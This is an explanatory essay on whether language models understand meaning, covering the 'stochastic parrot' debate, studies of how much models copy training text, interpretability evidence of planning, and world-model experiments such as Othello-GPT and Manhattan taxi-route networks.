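| Externalism | Its words refer if it belongs to the speech community | The same, since reference doesn't require perception | None |
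| Library view | Its words refer derivatively | Much the same | None |
| Baggio and Murphy's internalism | Its text can be about things, but it doesn't refer to them | Images alone don't supply the missing mental structures | None stated for ordinary tasks |
| Accountability | Makes no assertions unless it is answerable for them | The same | Only if accountability includes consistency |

Conceptual-role semantics is the theory most closely connected to performance. A concept's role includes the inferences a system draws with it, so a model with the wrong role for "fridge" will probably make mistakes about what happens to cheese in one. If a model reliably answers such questions correctly, including new ones, that is some evidence that it has the relevant part of the concept. The theory doesn't predict which relations a model will fail to learn from text.

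According to externalism, whether a model's words refer depends very little on what the model can do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model could be totally incompetent about a subject and still refer to the things it is wrong about. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and suppose that it becomes as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. On the externalist account, its words still wouldn't refer, because they have no history of reference. A critic who predicts that a model will fail because its words don't refer therefore needs another premise linking reference to ability, and externalism doesn't provide one.

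Adding images to training makes the most difference on the conceptual-role view, because a beech's appearance can become part of the concept of a beech. Piantadosi and Hill note that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgements better than text-only ones, but still lack much of what people know, including the goals behind people's words. Training on images doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. When Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models images with conflicting text, many answers copied the text. They also trained a robot-control model on scenes in which a visual tag always identified the task. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction provided the same information.

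On any of these theories, a text-only model still can't pick out a beech in a photograph, but that is because it can't take images as input, as in Bender and Koller's photograph test.

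## The phrase "stochastic parrot" and the claims it combines

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument about form and meaning a slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it produces plausible text with no meaning behind it. "Stochastic" means random according to some set of probabilities. Bender's co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and the two leaders of Google's AI ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell").

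The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and most of the paper is about the drawbacks of building large models. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues also warned that web text overrepresents the views of privileged groups, that datasets had grown too large for anyone to document, and that researchers were putting too much effort into scoring well on tests. They wanted developers to weigh the drawbacks before building a model, and to collect only as much data as they could document. These criticisms don't depend on whether a model understands language, because one that did could still waste electricity and repeat racist text.

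Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She wanted an explanation first and said she would plan to resign if she didn't get one. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says she was fired. The dispute made the paper widely known before its presentation in March 2021.

### Five claims in one passage

The phrase comes from a subsection about why people find generated text coherent. Bender and colleagues write that such text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. A few sentences later they describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but not by meaning. The passage makes at least five claims:

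| Claim | What it is about | What evidence could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The output recombines sequences from the training data | Mechanism | Comparisons of output with training text, and studies of how a model picks its words |
| No communicative intent lies behind it | Mostly meaning | Depends on what counts as an intent |
| No model of the world lies behind it | Mechanism | Probes and interventions |
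| No model of the reader lies behind it | Mechanism | Probes and interventions |
| The reader supplies the coherence | Readers and meaning | Studies of readers, which can't show whether the text also has a meaning of its own |

Bender and colleagues explain all three absences by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine has no ability to do so. This argument is reasonable for intent but weaker for the two internal models. Someone who had only read other people's letters could still learn a good deal about the world and about how writers adapt to their readers. Whether a language model can do the same is the question in the octopus dispute. Post-training also weakens the premise, because a labeler who ranks answers is a reader whose reactions affect the model.

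A footnote in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes the claim about intent harder to test. According to the footnote, a larger system that steers a language model towards a certain style or topic does not thereby have communicative intent. One clear way to distinguish steering from intent, it suggests, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. But a court could make a company accountable for its chatbot without changing anything inside the model. The test also fits badly with Bender and Koller's definition of intent, which covers liars, because an anonymous liar intends to convey something but may never be held accountable for it.

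The paper separately claims that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding. It cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions and found that the models had been relying on them. This is good evidence about those models and tests, but it can't establish that every success has the same cause. Bender and colleagues also ask what anyone would learn if a large enough model manipulated form well enough to "cheat its way through" tests of understanding. If success is described as cheating, even a perfect score would not count as understanding.

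### How much generated text is new

The first claim is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare a model's output with its training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) did this in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of analyses they called RAVEN. They tested four models, including GPT-2, all trained only to predict text, like the systems the parrot paper describes. They had each model continue a human-written passage, then checked which runs of words and grammatical structures in the continuation also occurred in the training data. Because people also reuse common phrases, they used human text from outside the training data as a baseline.

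The models' text was considerably less novel than the human text in small units, such as the link between a verb and its object, but as novel or more so in larger units, such as the structure of a whole sentence. Of the sentences Transformer-XL generated, 74% had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words, including "IKEA-ness". But the models sometimes copied at length, in a few cases passages of more than 1,000 words.

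Whether this makes a model a parrot depends on how long the "sequences" are. If they are sentences or paragraphs, the description is wrong for most of the output but right for some. If they are single words or short phrases, the description is right, but it also applies to people, who build nearly every sentence from familiar words. Models' output is less novel than people's in these small units, but the difference is one of degree.

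McCoy and colleagues checked GPT-2's novel sentences by hand and found that they were usually grammatical but fairly often had problems of meaning, such as contradicting themselves. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that had learned form better than meaning, though the result concerns a model from 2019. Their search for matching text would also miss close paraphrases, so it probably underestimates copying in a looser sense.

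Larger models still copy from their training data. Bender and colleagues cite work that extracted personal information from a language model's training data and found that larger models were more vulnerable to this. But a model can memorise some passages and still compose most of its output.

### Planning a rhyme and finding a capital

Novel output could still come from a purely local process that picks each word to fit the last few, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. A model's raw activity is hard to interpret because each internal number takes part in many computations. The team therefore trained a substitute network whose parts, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable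 thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, could come from a direct association between the two cities or from two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph contained both routes. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a stored phrase linking Dallas to Austin would not produce. This shows that the model used an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and that it could combine that result with the request for a capital.

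In the other case, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there produced a line that ended in "habit", and adding a "green" feature produced one that ended in "green". The same changes at other positions had no effect. The model had therefore settled on candidate endings early and chosen the words in between to reach one of them.

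These interventions are strong evidence about the cases they cover, but the cases were selected. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network only approximates the model, so the graphs omit whatever it fails to capture. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the study can't show that predicting text is enough to produce planning.

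*What's the Plan?* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a much simpler method that works on many models. It describes the Haiku study as qualitative. The method adds a vector to a model's internal activity before the model writes the second line, then checks whether the rhyme changes, for instance to words ending in "-ight". The rhyme changed across the models tested, and the same method could change the answer to a question. In most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, steering worked at the last word of the first line rather than at the line break. This suggests a less elaborate process than in Claude, because a model could carry forward only the sound of that word without having chosen a particular rhyme yet.

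Piantadosi and Hill guessed in 2022 that large models do some implicit planning, and these studies support that guess. Planning is compatible with next-token prediction, since a model that works out where a line is going can better predict its next word. The results count against the word "haphazardly", but they bear less on communicative intent. A state that stands for "rabbit" and guides the words leading up to it resembles a plan, but Bender and Koller's intents are about things outside language, and this plan is only about which word to use. An interpretationist might accept the plan as a simple kind of intention if it explained enough of the model's behaviour.

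### Representations that are ready to become words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) looks for a more general mechanism. Its main idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain does most of its processing automatically and makes a small part of it widely available, so that a person can report it and use it in deliberate reasoning. The Anthropic team argues that language models have developed something that functions similarly.

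Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a pattern of internal activity would affect the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens picks out the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". Averaging matters because a pattern that pushes the model towards a word in many contexts more plausibly stands for the concept than one that does so in a single sentence, perhaps by accident.

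The team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space. It lies in a band of the model's middle layers, and MindBlog reports that it had all five properties the team associated with a workspace. If this is right, the model keeps some concepts in a form it can put into words or use in further computation. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the model contains only sequences of forms and their probabilities.

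The lens selects representations by their effect on later words, which favours the conclusion that the model can express them in words. Evidence that the model also uses them for reasoning is more informative. The lens provides little information about concepts that affect behaviour without being close to any word, and it doesn't show whether a representation associated with the word "cheese" is connected to cheese itself.

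Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, discuss the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, and the team revised the report partly in response. Experts therefore scrutinized the report, but their comments are not a replication by another laboratory. Their question about consciousness is also separate from the "stochastic parrot" claims, because Bender and colleagues deny intent and internal models in their passage but don't mention consciousness.

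None of the three Anthropic results directly tests whether a model represents its reader. They provide only indirect evidence on the world-model claim, since knowing that Dallas is in Texas is a small piece of geography. Experiments on board games and maps test that claim more thoroughly.

### What the authors say now

The word "parrot" suggests repetition, and many people explain the phrase that way. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview with Bender and the co-author of her book about AI hype, says that the models repeat their training data probabilistically. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) similarly describes a chatbot that has learned to repeat whatever is most likely in each conversation.

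Mitchell rejected the strong version of this in her March 2026 essay *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, writing that language models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text". In her account, they use learned representations to parrot shorter spans, based on how probable each span is as a continuation. This fits McCoy and colleagues' results fairly well, but it leaves open how short a span can be before "parroting" stops distinguishing a model from a person.

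She also distinguished language models from the AI systems that developers build with them, and said that the phrase doesn't apply to those systems. This limits the slogan considerably, since most people who use it have a product such as ChatGPT in mind. The distinction fits the 2021 paper's definition of a language model as a system trained to predict strings. But in drawing it, she didn't concede that the larger systems have communicative intent, which the paper's footnote had already denied for steered models.

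Mitchell also sees the phrase as a warning against inferring intelligence from fluent language, which people do because they associate the two. She is right that fluency alone doesn't justify this conclusion. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't justify the opposite conclusion either, because it doesn't reveal which internal processes the model learned.

Bender's own essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, followed in May, and IEEE Spectrum published an interview on 30 June in which she revisited the paper. In the essay, she denied that the phrase is an argument or an empirical hypothesis. Her denial is reasonable if it concerns only the two words, since a metaphor can be apt or misleading but not true or false. It doesn't cover the sentences around them. "It has no model of the world" is a claim about what is inside a system, as is any claim about how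 the system assembles its output.

Some of her other statements sound like empirical claims. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives a random stock answer whatever the question. Taken literally, the comparison is wrong, because a language model's answer depends on the question, as the switch from Austin to Sacramento shows. She may have meant that correct and incorrect answers come about in the same way, because nothing in the process is meant to make answers true. This argument is stronger against a model trained only to predict text than against one that developers have also rewarded for passing automatic checks.

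At other times Bender makes claims that no performance could refute. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. In El País, Bender said that language models manipulate only form, which is the premise of the octopus paper. In November she repeated her point about readers, telling El Español that people imagine a mind behind a text because human writers use context and knowledge, but that no such mind exists behind a language model's text. Evidence about copying or planning doesn't affect the first of these claims, and it bears on the other two only if some internal processes would count as meaning or as a mind.

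### Seven claims under one label

An analysis published on the forum LessWrong in 2026 argues that "stochastic parrot" has stayed in use so long because it stands for at least seven different claims. Critics who lose the argument about one claim can move to another without noticing, and people who agree on the slogan may disagree about what would refute it. The table lists the analysis's name and verdict for each claim, then any support for it in the 2021 paper.

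| Version | Claim | Verdict in the analysis | Basis in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Output is only statistical transitions between symbols | Refuted | The "stitching" sentence, read in isolation |
| Unreasoning | Models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Weakened, or untestable on some definitions | Partial: it denies a model of the world |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent ability is brittle and fails on unfamiliar cases | Weakened | The discussion of accidental cues |
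| Frozen knowledge | A model with fixed parameters can't update its beliefs | Fails | Only a related worry that old data lag behind social change |
| Social normative | Reasoning requires being answerable for what one says | Survives as a claim about status, not ability | The footnote on accountability |
| Teleological | Models have no goals of their own | Refuted if empirical | Partial: it denies communicative intent |
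| Spiritual | Models lack consciousness or something non-physical | Immune to evidence | None |

Separating the claims is useful, and the point about shifting between them applies to both sides. Showing that a model writes new sentences refutes a claim about copying, but it doesn't show that the model has intentions or that anyone is accountable for what it writes.

Its reading of the paper is less reliable. The analysis takes the "stitching" sentence to describe a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on a limited number of previous ones. But Bender and colleagues explicitly contrast older models, which usually looked back five words or fewer, with transformers, which use much longer stretches of text. The analysis is also wrong to say that transformers are not Markovian, at least in the formal sense. GPT-2's next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens in its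 window, which holds up to 1,024 of them. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of possible full windows is

50,257¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴

No training set could contain enough text to count what follows every possible context, so GPT-2 has to compute its probabilities from more general patterns. The important difference is between looking up counts and computing an answer, and a Markov model can do either.

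The chronology of the frozen-knowledge version is also doubtful. According to the analysis, Bender and colleagues could not have seen the evidence that models learn from examples in a prompt. But Brown and colleagues had demonstrated this with GPT-3 in 2020. Bender and colleagues cite that work and mention few-shot learning, though they describe few-shot learning as retraining on very small datasets.

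The list also omits grounding as a separate claim, although the parrot paper adopts it from Bender and Koller. A model could reason well about relations between words and still lack grounding, so neither the unreasoning version nor the social one covers it.

All seven versions are about the system, but the original passage is largely about the people who read its output. In a postscript written after reading Mitchell's essay, the analyst doubts that the phrase was originally a warning against treating AI as human, and finds that warning only in the following paragraph. The text supports Mitchell's reading. The sentence that introduces the parrot begins by contrasting what a language model is with "how it may seem when we observe its output", and that sentence ends a subsection about how people interpret language.

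## World models inside systems trained on sequences

Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text is based on any model of the world. This claim is hard to check on ordinary English because nobody can list the full state of the world a sentence describes. Researchers have therefore trained networks on sequences from much smaller worlds, such as a board game, a robot on a grid, the streets of Manhattan or a planet's orbit. They know the exact state of these worlds at every step, so they can look for that state inside the network.

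### Reading, intervention and generalisation

Three tests help to judge whether a network has a world model, each more demanding than the one before:

1. *Reading.* A probe can recover the state of the domain from the network's internal activity.
2. *Intervention.* When researchers change the activity so that it stands for a different state, the output changes to suit that state.
3. *Generalisation.* The output stays right in situations unlike those in the training data.

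A network can pass the reading test and fail the others. In a board game, the list of moves determines the position, so any record of the moves, even a tape recording, also contains the position in a sense. A powerful probe might compute the position itself from the stored moves. Even if the network computes the position, it might never use it. An intervention can show that the network does use it, but the network may still lose track of the state in unusual situations.

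A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the network may store the state in a form that the probe can't read, as happened in the best-known of these experiments.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' colours, which keep changing. The written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, such as A4 or H6, and not the colours of the discs.

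Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and the data included no description of the board as a grid. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

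They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's internal values, was wrong on at least 20% of squares, little better than the roughly 27% error on an untrained network. A more complex probe with an extra layer cut the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%. This comparison makes it unlikely that the low error came only from the complex probe's own computation.

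Li and colleagues took a partly played game and chose one disc to flip. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that disc switched to the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Measured against the same altered boards, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edited network averaged 0.06 errors. These boards are the best evidence in the study because the training data couldn't have contained them.

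The edit worked best when the researchers repeated it across five layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) compares a transformer's internal activity to scratch paper that every layer can read and write on. If someone changes the representation of the board in only one layer, later layers may still read traces of the old board.

The linear probe failed because it was looking for the wrong feature. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. When black is to move, a black disc counts as "mine", and one turn later the same disc counts as "yours". A linear probe for "black" would have to pick out "mine" on some turns and "yours"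 on others, which a weighted sum can't do well. When the researchers probed for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, linear accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

Some of the board is easy to guess without any model of the game, since an unflipped disc keeps its original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with summaries of the moves that ignore flips, the fullest of which is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The paper concluded that the case for a world model is strongest when the probes use the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and found very similar board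 features in all of them, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one network.

### Programs that steer a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, took more care to separate what the network represents from what the probe learns. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. They kept five commands, which make the robot move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up.

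Each of the 500,000 training examples gave five pairs of grids, written as text, showing the situation before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The examples left out the grids in between, so the network had no record of where the robot was after, say, the third command. Given five new pairs after training, the network wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time.

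The pairs of grids resemble unit tests. Bender and Koller thought such tests could teach a learner meaning only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's network was an ordinary transformer trained to predict the next token, so this experiment is evidence against that requirement.

Jin and Rinard used three probes of increasing complexity to read the network's internal state as it generated each command. The probes predicted which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting point and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most complex probe scored 82.3%, averaged over the three properties.

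But the network might have stored only the list of commands, and the probe might have computed the robot's position from them. To test this, the researchers changed the meaning of the commands and trained new probes on the same internal activity. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". The robot ends up one square to the east, but if "left" and "right" swap meanings, it ends up one square to the west. If the network stored only the commands, probes should learn either version about equally well, but if it tracks the robot's position under the original meanings, the swapped version should be harder to learn.

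| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | Probe with one extra layer | Probe with two extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five commands reassigned | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

Every probe did better with the original meanings, as the researchers expected if the network represents the robot's situation. But the most complex probe still scored 80.6% on swapped meanings that the network had no reason to represent, so only the gap of 1.7 percentage points between its two scores supports the claim in that comparison. The gap is larger when all the commands change, but the new meanings might also be harder for any probe to work out. Swapping left and right is a cleaner control because, on an open grid, it just mirrors the robot's path.

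Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changed the meaning of the commands but not the network's activity. They therefore didn't test whether the network uses the robot's position when it chooses the next command. Their network passed a well-controlled version of the reading test, whereas Othello-GPT passed both the reading test and the intervention test.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

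In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual checks are too easy to pass. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random would contain no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves would be legal because columns are rarely full.

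The researchers proposed looking at longer continuations. Let L(*s*) be the set of all legal ways to continue a sequence *s*. If two sequences *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same state, then

L(*s*₁) = L(*s*₂)

and if they lead to different states, the two sets should differ. The *compression* test checks the first condition. For a taxi, two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same directions from there. The *distinction* test takes two different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

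To apply these tests, the researchers trained transformers on simulated taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a compass direction for every turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The table's detour columns show how many routes stayed valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn.

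| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when just one turn in a hundred was a detour, it failed on nearly a third of trips, whereas a driver who knew the city would take another street. This is strong evidence that a network can have near-perfect results on trips without detours, and a high probe score, and still fail to generalise.

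Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the random-walk network produced. The map had streets running in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent and that its errors weren't just occasional slips.

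The Othello-GPT network trained on random games fared better. It did well at compression and distinction, and kept making legal moves when the researchers forced it into unusual ones. Li and colleagues had also trained a version on championship games, which failed both tests and broke down as soon as the researchers introduced detours. In both domains, networks learned more about the rules from random sequences than from purposeful ones, probably because experts and efficient drivers rarely visit most of the positions they could reach. The championship collection was also much smaller, at about 140,000 games, which may explain some of the difference in Othello.

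### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

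Johannes Kepler could predict the planets well from the shapes of their orbits, but it was Isaac Newton who explained those shapes by a force:

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned something like Newton's law, it should need only a little extra training to predict forces. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

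They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used software to search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formula differed for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The software found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

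This shows that accurate prediction didn't give the network a usable law of gravitation. The network may still have had some model of orbits, because a system can predict a planet's path by continuing its ellipse, without calculating any force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first identified a problem with the original network's input, which represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. The tokens for neighbouring positions therefore started out no more similar than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Such an imprecise representation of space would make it hard for a network to calculate distances, let alone forces.

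Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates instead, adding noise to past positions to make the networks more robust. They also varied how many past positions each network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

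Two positions favour Newton's approach because, over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

The network already has the current and previous positions, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a longer history, it can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and this gave more accurate predictions.

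These results weaken the claim that transformers can't learn Newton's law from orbits, but they rest only on the reading test. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force represented inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Their simulations were also simpler because the sun's pull was the same in all of them, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in the earlier network's data.

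### Local heuristics or an internal map

Vafa and colleagues suggest in the orbit study that such networks learn heuristics, local rules that work in common cases, rather than a single coherent model. They cite two investigations from 2024, by jylin04 and others on Othello and by Nikankin and others on arithmetic, which concluded that the networks computed their answers with "bags of heuristics". An Othello heuristic might be that an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs is probably a legal move. Enough rules like this could give the right answer in nearly every ordinary game.

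Some evidence from Othello fits this explanation. In the orbit study, an Othello network retrained to draw the board often got the colours wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. It seemed to have kept only as much of the board as it needed for its original task. However, the top predictions of the networks in that study were legal only about 90% of the time, so the result may not apply to Othello-GPT, which was almost never wrong.

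Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in Othello-GPT too. Late in a game, legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could, which would not happen if the network always computed the moves from the board. Editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.11 errors per position instead of 1.99. The most plausible reading is that the network uses both the board and some shortcuts.

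The two explanations for the taxi network's mistakes make different predictions. If the network has only heuristics, researchers should find no accurate map inside it. If it has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, they should be able to find the map and reduce the mistakes by strengthening the network's record of that position.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tested this on the random-walk network from the taxi study. They averaged the network's activity at each intersection and used the differences between these averages to make a vector for each one. These vectors identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Probes also recovered the next intersection for 89.2% of the legal moves tested.

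Their main intervention was a kind of teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and that intersection T is also one move away but requires a different turn. The researchers subtracted the vector for X from the network's activity *h* and added the one for T:

*h*′ = *h* + 1.5*u*ₜ − 1.5*u*ₓ

In 93% of 200 such scenes, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from T. It never did so without the edit, and in only 8% of scenes when the researchers used vectors for random intersections. A separate part of the network's activity indicated the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

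The strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew seems to have come mostly from the network mistracking the taxi's position. Its vectors for thousands of intersections share a small space and overlap. When a trip was long and still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and the vector for another intersection could override it. The network then chose a turn that was legal at that other intersection. Vafa and colleagues' comparison, which used random errors, probably produced a better map because random errors don't reproduce this kind of confusion.

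The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The network represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. What went wrong came later, as it assessed long and difficult continuations. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, all the results improved:

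| Test | Original network | With its position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with only legal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This is the best evidence so far against a pure heuristics explanation, at least for this network. It also corrects the taxi study's claim that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map", because one of them had recovered it almost completely. The study's warning about fragility still holds. The network failed the generalisation test, and it failed on more than a quarter of the trips with detours even after reinforcement, so losing track of its position can't be its only problem.

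In the two networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and neither network coped with detours. Both still had a working compass, and heading in roughly the right direction without a detailed map is much closer to what the heuristics explanation predicts. The original probes had located the taxi over 90% of the time in networks of this kind, so the results of the reading test may depend heavily on how researchers carry it out.

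Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpret the finding that networks group together states with the same legal moves. In the random-walk network, intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar vectors. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn will often be legal anyway. Such grouping therefore can't by itself show that a network lacks a detailed map.

### What small networks can show about large language models

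A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can form an internal representation of whatever produced the sequence, and can use that representation. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network are two clear examples, and nobody programmed the board or the map into either. These experiments refute the argument that a system must lack a world model simply because it was trained to predict sequences.

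These results don't show that the systems understand anything, or that their tokens refer to real squares and streets. Othello-GPT would have learned the same things if the same data had come from an abstract puzzle that nobody had played on a board. Someone who follows Harnad can accept all of these results and still regard the model's symbols as ungrounded.

The Othello results do not show that a large language model has a world model of everyday life. After the Othello study, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that "LLMs build world models" and connected this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines his argument and accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but only within Othello. Applying the conclusion to language models requires more evidence, because their training data differ from Othello-GPT's in two important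 ways.

English text is less complete than a list of Othello moves, which determines the whole board. A paragraph about a kitchen leaves out most of what is in the kitchen. Coverage also differs. The networks with the best world models learned from random sequences that covered their small worlds thoroughly, whereas people write for a purpose and tend to leave out what everyone knows. In this respect, ordinary text is more like records of championship games or efficient taxi routes. But the text used to train language models is enormously varied, so it might provide the coverage that those smaller datasets lacked.

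The taxi study also tested large language models on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. This is direct evidence that a language model can answer well and still behave inconsistently. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4 represented, because the taxi network also scored poorly on compression even though it represented the right intersection. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

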